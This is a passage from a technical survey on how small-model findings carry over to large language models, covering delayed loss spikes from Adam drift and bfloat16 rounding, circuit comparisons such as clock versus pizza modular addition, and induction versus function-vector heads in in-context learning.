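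Models with gains could still fail much later. The researchers trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Two runs had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate rose steadily and never recovered. The researchers call this a time-bomb spike, although it is a delayed form of slow divergence. Shorter runs of a 28-million-parameter model ended before the severe damage appeared. A small reproduction can therefore miss a failure because its training run is too short, even if the model is large enough.

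### A harmless shift that becomes harmful

Before a time bomb, the output logits drift together in one direction. In exact arithmetic, this should not change the predictions or the loss, because adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies each *e*^*y*ᵢ and their sum *Z* by the same factor, *e*^*c*, which cancels.

Training does not change either. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit *i* is *p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The output layer computes each logit from a list of weights *w*ᵢ for that token, and passes this correction back to the rest of the network:

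Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) *w*ᵢ

Adding the same list *m* to every *w*ᵢ shifts all the logits equally and adds *m* × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) to the correction. That extra term is zero because the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1.

The same fact explains why Adam causes the drift. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the output weights cancel across the vocabulary, so the average weight stays the same. Adam divides each change by its own √*u*, which varies greatly between common and rare tokens. Changes of +1 and −1 cancel, but if Adam divides the first by 2 and the second by 1, they become +0.5 and −1, which sum to −0.5. This net change is larger at higher learning rates and has more time to accumulate in longer runs.

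The drift becomes harmful because of rounding. Most large models do their multiplications in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits of precision. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Shifting both logits by −1,025 gives −1,025 and −1,024. In bfloat16 both round to −1,024, so the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5, and no later step can recover the difference.

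To test whether rounding was responsible, the researchers changed only the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models. The table shows how many of five runs developed a time bomb. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 16-bit multiplication, 32-bit stored weights | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
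| 16-bit throughout | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which stayed stable, so growth alone did not cause the failure within the length of these runs. In the 16-bit runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. This probably also explains why the output-logit failure that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced came so late in training.

### Why a shared cure does not identify the cause

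The researchers also prevented time bombs without raising the precision. They replaced AdamW with gradient descent with momentum in the output layer alone, so that the changes to its weights cancelled again. Two existing remedies, z-loss and subtracting the average output weights after every step, also worked, although they were designed to control the logits. All three methods kept the rounding error small, even though each acts on a different part of training.

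The study presents this as a sign that rounding is the shared mechanism. On its own, this is weak evidence, because any method that limits the logits also limits their rounding error, whether or not that error causes the spikes. The 32-bit runs are much stronger evidence, because the logits grew in those runs but the rounding error did not. Without them, a researcher who saw z-loss work could reasonably have concluded that large logits were harmful in themselves.

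Rounding can also corrupt the gradient of the loss when a model is very confident. Another experiment used a corrected version of softmax that fixes this without stopping the drift. With 32-bit stored weights, the correction prevented time bombs for the whole run, even though the rounding error in the logits kept growing. With 16-bit weights, it only delayed them. So the error in the logits may cause time bombs only in combination with a second rounding error, at least in some settings.

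Replacing AdamW in the output layer also suppressed the fast spikes, at learning rates where z-loss failed. If the same replacement stabilized a large run, that would not show whether the run would otherwise have had fast spikes or a time bomb.

### Rounding in the normalization layers

Su and colleagues found another way rounding can ruin training, in 8-bit and 6-bit formats where blocks of 32 numbers share a scale factor. The gains in a normalization layer often have nearly equal values, such as 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. In one of the 8-bit formats, the largest number such a block can hold is 0.875, so all five gains become 0.875. This puts a consistent error in the gradients.

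High learning rates cause instability at any precision, so Su and colleagues had to separate their effects from those of low precision. They trained each small network twice, from the same weights and on the same batches, once in 32-bit arithmetic and once at low precision. At a learning rate of 0.001, some networks failed in every format. At 0.0005, two failed in 32-bit arithmetic and six in 8-bit, so the researchers looked for the effects of rounding around that rate. Keeping the gains at higher precision delayed the failure but did not prevent it, which suggests that other rounded numbers contributed.

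They then tried remedies from the small network on language models. Training became stable when they either kept the layers' intermediate results in bfloat16 or rounded only when computing the model's outputs, not its gradients.

### Finding the cause in a large run

No mechanism has been firmly tied to the spikes in the largest runs. Farid lists their type as an open problem, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* cautions that its findings may not carry over to larger models at ordinary learning rates. Adam's lag has the best support so far. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Molybog and colleagues that gradients in a network's early layers, along with Adam's averages of their squares, can shrink almost to zero and then jump. Bai's team saw gradients shrink in some layers before the spike in their 187-million-parameter model. This matches only one element of a signature, and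 nobody has tested the cause in a very large run.

The spikes in the largest K2-Horizon run fit a time bomb less well. In the first phase, half the spikes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, whereas the loss does not recover after a time bomb. In one wide spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still too high more than 400 steps later. But rolling back to about 2,100 steps before the spike avoided it, and such a short rollback would probably not undo a drift that had built up over much of the run.

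The following measurements could separate the candidates.

| Candidate | What to look for before the spike | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult | Curvature of the loss above 2/η, then lower after the spike | Lower the learning rate |
| Lag in Adam | *u* still falling in some layers while their gradients rise | Lower β₂ |
| Rounded output logits | A growing gap between the logits and a 32-bit recalculation of them | Compute the output layer in 32-bit |
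| Rounded gains | Many gains stuck at the largest number their block can hold | Store the gains at higher precision |

All of these except the curvature take fairly little compute to measure. The overall gradient norm, which most teams already record, is not enough. In the largest K2-Horizon model, it gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

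A replay is the stronger test, and the problem at step 199,538 was a good candidate because it recurred in five of six attempts. If it had recurred just as often with a 32-bit output layer but stopped with a lower β₂, Adam's lag would be the more likely cause. The team would have needed several replays with each change, because one of the six attempts got past that step without any change.

A replay also has to start early enough. Su and colleagues trained a small network at low precision, and it diverged around step 5,100. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. A replay from a late checkpoint could therefore wrongly rule out the true cause. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps permanently, so a team that does the same would have to run its replays before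 deleting the rest.

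## Evidence from inside the networks: what counts as a shared mechanism

Replaying a failed training run can show what made it go wrong. To study an ability of a trained network, such as adding numbers or recalling a name, researchers look instead for its circuit, the subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour. They can then compare the circuits of a small and a large model. Whether the two models count as sharing a mechanism depends on the level of comparison, because two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently.

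### Three levels of agreement

| Level | What the networks share | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The same output for the same input | Run both on chosen inputs |
| Algorithm | The same intermediate results, combined in the same way | Swap internal values between runs |
| Arrangement | Corresponding components with corresponding jobs | Ablate corresponding components |

An interchange intervention copies some of a network's internal values from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 1, then copies the group's values from the second run into the first. If the suspicion is right, the swap replaces 3 with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, the answer should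 be 1 + 6 = 7. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches that of the suspected algorithm.

Researchers often study language models by swapping a component's values between a run on a normal prompt and a run on a corrupted one that lacks the crucial information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes putting the corrupted values into the normal run to test whether the component is necessary, and doing the reverse to test whether it is sufficient.

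Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used ablation to test the arrangement in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one almost every time. Xu grouped attention heads by what they attend to and replaced each group's output with its average. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

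| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, while the other two models do better without them. Removing the Pythia heads that attend strongly to the right name does no harm, even though their attention suggests that they perform the task. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This lowered the score by 10 points on average in OLMo, so the 17 points in the second row are weak evidence. In OLMoE it lowered the score by less than one point.

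These models use nearly the same number of parameters per token but differ in design, training data or both. So if a small model from one family and a large model from another have different arrangements, size may not be the cause.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could be using either of two algorithms.

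Both algorithms begin by placing each number *a* on a circle:

*E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

Here *p* is the number of positions on the clock and *k* sets how far around the circle each step goes. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplying their coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint, which needs only addition and absolute values. They give a candidate answer *c* these output logits:

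clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a logit of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 1 if the inputs are equal, 0.71 if they are three hours apart, and 0 if they are six hours apart. At six hours the midpoint is always the centre, so the algorithm gives the same output for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of *k*. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

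The extra factor also provides a way to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong's team measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs of inputs with the same gap:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same gap) / (spread among all pairs)

If the gap largely determines the logit, the ratio is near 0. It was 0.17 for a network with fixed, uniform attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention, which suggested that the first used the pizza algorithm and the second used the clock algorithm. A second measure compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the inputs, so the two responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

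Fitting a formula to the outputs would have been less decisive. With the pizza network restricted to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, but the clock formula still explained 75%, and a researcher who had considered only the clock might have accepted that fit.

A network's size affected which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of one-layer networks from 32 to 512 and the strength of attention from one extreme to the other. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, but wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. At some attention strengths, therefore, a narrow network uses the clock and a wide one uses the pizza, and both answer every question correctly.

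Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks, and examined the values entering the first layer after attention. A true clock should produce a circle there, but both networks produced the filled disc that comes from averaging two points, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. When they trained hundreds more networks, neither of Zhong's measures always separated the two kinds. However, the second measure still differed considerably between them on average, and a few units in the ordinary-attention networks showed the multiplied term that a clock needs.

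*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more abstract common description. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each circle in a network similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave one. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm.

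The right description depends on which findings a researcher wants to apply from one network to another. The abstract description predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of *p*, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed in both kinds of network. But it does not predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. To predict those errors, the researcher needs to know whether the gap between the inputs matters.

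### Circuits in small and large language models

Researchers can't overlay the circuits of two language models of different sizes, because the components don't match one to one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first scored how much each of the small model's attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each token separately) mattered for a task. They then trained a map to convert these scores into scores for the large model's components. During training, they ran the large model with high-scoring components close to their normal values and the rest close to corrupted values, and adjusted the map until the output was nearly normal. A penalty kept the map from giving every component a high score.

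They tested the result by keeping only the large model's highest-scoring components, in sets of increasing size, and averaging how much of its normal performance remained. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. The last column is the ratio of the transferred and direct scores after subtracting a random map's score from each.

| Small and large model | Random map | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Share recovered |
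|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues do not subtract the random score, which makes their 28–33% recovery figures for the Qwen models look much better. The success in the first row is also less impressive than it seems, because the circuit found directly in the 3B model was itself poor.

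Some of the transferred score came from the map alone. When the team shuffled the small model's scores before applying the map, the result for multiple-choice questions fell from 0.48 to 0.27, close to random. On a set of easy science questions, however, the shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with at most 0.54 for the unshuffled scores. The map had apparently learned which parts of the large model matter for many tasks. Even a perfect transfer would show only that important components correspond, because the method does not test what those components compute.

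Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the shape of circuits in six models, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: completing sentences with the right name (as in Xu's study), copying from a repeated sequence (which induction heads do), and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took.

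| Model | Names | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 (the study gives both) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family predicts these numbers far better than size does. Venkatesh attributes this to attention design. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, whereas in Qwen2.5, groups of heads share them. The 28 heads in the largest model share four sets, so damage to one set affects seven heads, which would make a circuit look concentrated. But the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention design.

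The concentration may also reflect general damage to the model. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer, which processes the raw input, so removing it might impair nearly any task. Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out because they were heads in other layers. Xu had used random heads from the same layers as controls, and in OLMo, removing random heads from the earliest layers cut accuracy at continuing sequences such as days and months by 57 points on average.

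Size still affected where the circuits were. In the smallest Qwen model, the most important head for names was in the last layer, and the most important head for facts was in the fifth. Removing every head in the first layer cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model and by over 90% in the larger two. A researcher who used the smallest model to choose a layer to intervene on in the largest would have chosen the wrong one.

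### Different circuits, or different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about circuits within a single model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that one task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested whether each circuit worked on the other variants, using this measure:

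faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

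Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Their five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. They extracted 75 circuits, which looked noticeably different for common and rare words but did the same thing. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also worked.

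Redundancy can explain why the circuits differ. If either of two connections can carry a signal, an algorithm that prunes connections one by one will delete whichever it tests first and keep the other, so which one ends up in the circuit depends on small accidents. Indeed, when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with new words of the same frequency, they again got different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly detected two mechanisms.

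The studies' results agree on copying, which Rai and colleagues also tested. All nine of their copying pairs transferred in both directions. Their results also support the view that comparing connections is a poor test. Pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions had a typical overlap of 0.54 (the number of shared connections divided by the number found in at least one of the two circuits), and those that transferred in only one direction had 0.55. Where neither circuit transferred, the overlap was lower, but still 0.45.

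The remaining disagreement is largely about how detailed the description of a mechanism should be. The model might find the first and the eighth object by the same algorithm, which looks up the position of the box and then the object at that position, but use different connections for each. This counts as one mechanism if we compare algorithms and two if we compare connections. We can't use circuit transfer to decide between these descriptions, but we could use an interchange intervention, copying the internal value for "first position" into a question about the eighth and checking whether the model names the first object. The description in terms of connections is still the useful one for someone who wants to disable the lookup by cutting connections.

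A circuit that performs well on two tasks may be two mechanisms added together. When Rai's team mixed arithmetic questions with the box questions, they obtained a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit from boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic.

Comparisons between model sizes need a baseline, because if two circuits extracted from the same large model share only half their connections, a similar mismatch with a small model is no evidence of a different mechanism. Researchers also have to evaluate both circuits the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

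### Several explanations can pass the same test

A perfect score on an interchange test does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic problems and searched exhaustively for explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in many ways, including "either but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

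The team found 85 circuits inside this one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. The team also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect accuracy. Méloux's team describes explanations of networks as non-identifiable, a term from statistics. A quantity is non-identifiable if more than one value fits the data.

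The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number, at least up to four problems, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it does little to constrain an explanation. Richer tasks might constrain it more, but the 75 circuits in Pythia suggest that at least the choice of circuit remains ambiguous in language models.

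This weakens a common argument for a shared mechanism. Even if the same algorithm passes the interchange test in a small and a large model, a rival algorithm may also pass in both, or the models may share only the features the test can detect. The match is more convincing if researchers also show that rival algorithms fail at both sizes. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to meet several independent criteria and to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations as long as they predict and control the behaviour, a more practical standard that may be enough for choosing a remedy.

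### The extrapolator's circle

All these tests share a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a small model because the large one is too hard to take apart. But to show that the two share a mechanism, they seem to need to know the large model's mechanism already, which would make the small model unnecessary. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes many problems in language-model research as questions about the limits of this kind of inference. *Models and mechanisms*, which is about animal experiments, describes the challenge as showing that a model is suitable when information about the target is limited.

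The transferred circuits reduce the circularity without removing it. Shao and colleagues trained their map on the large model's own runs, so they still needed to know a lot about that model. But in one version they trained on five of the six tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth, so they didn't need to know that circuit in advance.

Steel replies with a strategy called comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the accessible system, then checks the target only at stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. An early difference matters only if it affects a later stage, so one late measurement can sometimes replace several early ones.

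Growing attention logits are a favourable case for comparing only some stages of a mechanism. Kimi K2 used a different optimizer from the small models, so the most likely difference between them was in why the logits grow. Because QK-Clip limits the logits whatever the cause, Kimi K2's developers could skip comparing causes and just measure the logits, which takes little compute. But checking whether large logits would have ruined the run would have taken a second run of the same size, so skipping the causes would save little of the compute needed for a full comparison.

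Modular addition is a harder test. Suppose a researcher finds the clock in a one-layer network and wants to know whether deeper networks use it too. The clock places the numbers on a circle, combines them, and reads off the answer. In Zhong's study, only 34% of one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and with two, three and four layers the figures were 10%, 12% and 6%. A researcher who knew about the pizza would check how the deeper network combines the numbers, which Zhong's two measures can show without taking the network apart. But the researcher would have had little reason to check for the circle, since earlier studies had reported nothing else, and so would have missed the stage where most of the deeper networks differed.

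Biologists have long experience of comparing species, which helps them judge which stages are likely to differ. Researchers who study networks usually have to build up that experience by repeating the full analysis at several widths and depths, within the limits of their compute, and seeing which stages change.

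## In-context learning: two small-model explanations tested in larger models

Researchers have learned something about which stages change with model size from studying in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, a language model will usually continue with "small". This ability drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3. Researchers then explained it in two ways in transformers with only a few layers. One is that certain attention heads copy patterns from earlier in the text. The other is that the network carries out a form of gradient descent while processing the prompt.

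### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head raises the output logit of B:

A B … A → B

It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The table shows how this works for the text "Ada Holt laughed. Ada".

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head | Does the record match the current token, "Ada"? |
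|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | None | No |
| 2 | Holt | Comes after "Ada" | Yes |
| 3 | laughed | Comes after "Holt" | No |
| 4 | . | Comes after "laughed" | No |
| 5 | Ada | Comes after "." | No |

At position 5 the induction head attends to "Holt" and makes it the likely next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model can't have induction heads of this kind, because the second head needs the output of the first.

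Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. Literal copying alone would not explain this, so they suggested that the heads also apply a looser rule, in which tokens only have to resemble earlier ones.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase early in training when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When a change to the architecture shifted when the heads formed, the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper grades its own evidence as follows:

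| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues relied on continuity to extend their conclusion from the small models on the left of this table to the large models on the right. Many of their measurements changed smoothly with model size, and they thought the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. But the measurements could also change smoothly if a second mechanism gradually took over in-context learning while the induction heads remained.

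### Function-vector heads

Function vectors soon provided a candidate for such a second mechanism. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers extract it from the outputs of a few attention heads while a model processes examples of the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) recounts that adding the vector for antonyms to a model's internal activity can make the model produce antonyms even without examples of them in the prompt.

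Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every head two scores.

For the induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it in the first half. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes there, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

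For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in prompts of ten examples, such as "hot: short, tall: cold", so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for that task. The score measures how much this moves the model towards the right answer. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of removing them on 19 others, with 100 prompts for each.

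The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads were mostly different. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing a large group of induction heads therefore tends to remove some function-vector heads as well.

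The first ablations seemed to support both explanations. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, but when they removed induction heads, they spared any that were in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two widened as models grew. Earlier studies that had found induction heads essential for learning from examples had not controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of heads.

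In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. This result is less precise than the others because the model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Function-vector scores were also very low, perhaps because the model is too small to develop function-vector heads properly. A researcher who studied only this model would have had little chance of discovering what drives in-context learning in the larger ones.

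The scores alone would not have shown the change either. Induction scores were similar at all sizes, and function-vector scores showed no clear trend. Llama 2 had very low function-vector scores, yet removing its function-vector heads still hurt performance more than removing its induction heads. As in Xu's study, only ablation showed how much a model depended on a head.

### Two measures with one name

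The two studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

If a model's average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. Yin and Steinhardt mainly used few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples.

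Copying probably helps much more with the first measure, because an ordinary text has often repeated names and phrases by its 500th token. In the prompt about opposites, the word "small" does not appear earlier, so a head that copies literally can't produce it. A model could also lose its ability to learn from worked examples and still predict ordinary text almost as well as before, since lists of worked examples are rare in ordinary text.

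The ablations fit this explanation. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The gap between the two effects shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from the earlier one mainly because of the choice of measure.

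Olsson and colleagues knew of both measures. They chose the loss because it did not depend on picking particular tasks, but acknowledged that it could not isolate specific behaviours. Other researchers then mistakenly treated a result about one measure as a result about the other.

Later work confirms that induction heads still matter in larger models on suitable tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model perform much worse. Removing random heads had little effect, but this control does not rule out a contribution from heads that score highly on both measures.

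Which mechanism dominates depends on token position and architecture as well as model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed each kind of head and measured the loss at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The increase in loss from removing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. In a model that had gained layers during training and in another that ran some of its layers twice, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. Both designs also relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than a standard model did.

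### From induction heads to function-vector heads

The best evidence for continuity comes from training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about when the induction heads formed and kept rising afterwards.

Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn induction, the simpler mechanism, first and build the more complex function-vector mechanism from it. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that the heads that seem to change combine induction with something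 else, and their induction scores fall as they do more besides induction. But function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal for accuracy, which is hard to explain if accuracy depends on the combination.

No one has directly tested either account. Researchers could prevent induction heads from forming during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop. If function-vector heads did not develop, the small-model mechanism would be a necessary stage in the development of the large-model one, even though induction heads no longer account for most of the in-context learning in the finished model.

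Some evidence also suggests that large models reuse the arrangement of induction heads for more abstract tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Some heads carried the extra "+1" from the examples to the new sum. They were arranged much like induction heads but carried a function instead of a token. The same groups of heads appeared in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though less clearly in one of them. These heads were in late layers, whereas earlier work found function-vector heads in early and middle layers, so the two may not be the same heads.

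Function-vector heads may not be a single mechanism either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found two groups of these heads in three Pythia models, one that pushed the output towards the answer the examples called for and another that pushed against it. Removing one group raised accuracy and removing the other lowered it, so an ablation that removes both measures only their net effect.

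The claim that small and large models share a mechanism is well supported for copying repeated text, at least up to a few billion parameters. It fails for few-shot learning in most of the models tested, because removing induction heads from a larger model does no more harm than removing other heads. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that induction heads can support in-context learning. Larger models may also pass through a stage in which they do, but this is unproven.

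### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

The second explanation is that the model uses the examples in a prompt as training data, even though its weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can give the same answer as a separate, simpler model that takes a step of gradient descent on the examples.

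Their simpler model is linear regression, which predicts *y* as *w* · *x* and has to find a good *w*. For *N* examples, the loss is

*L* = (1/2*N*) Σᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Starting from *w* = 0, one step with learning rate η gives

*w* = (η/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore

(η/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

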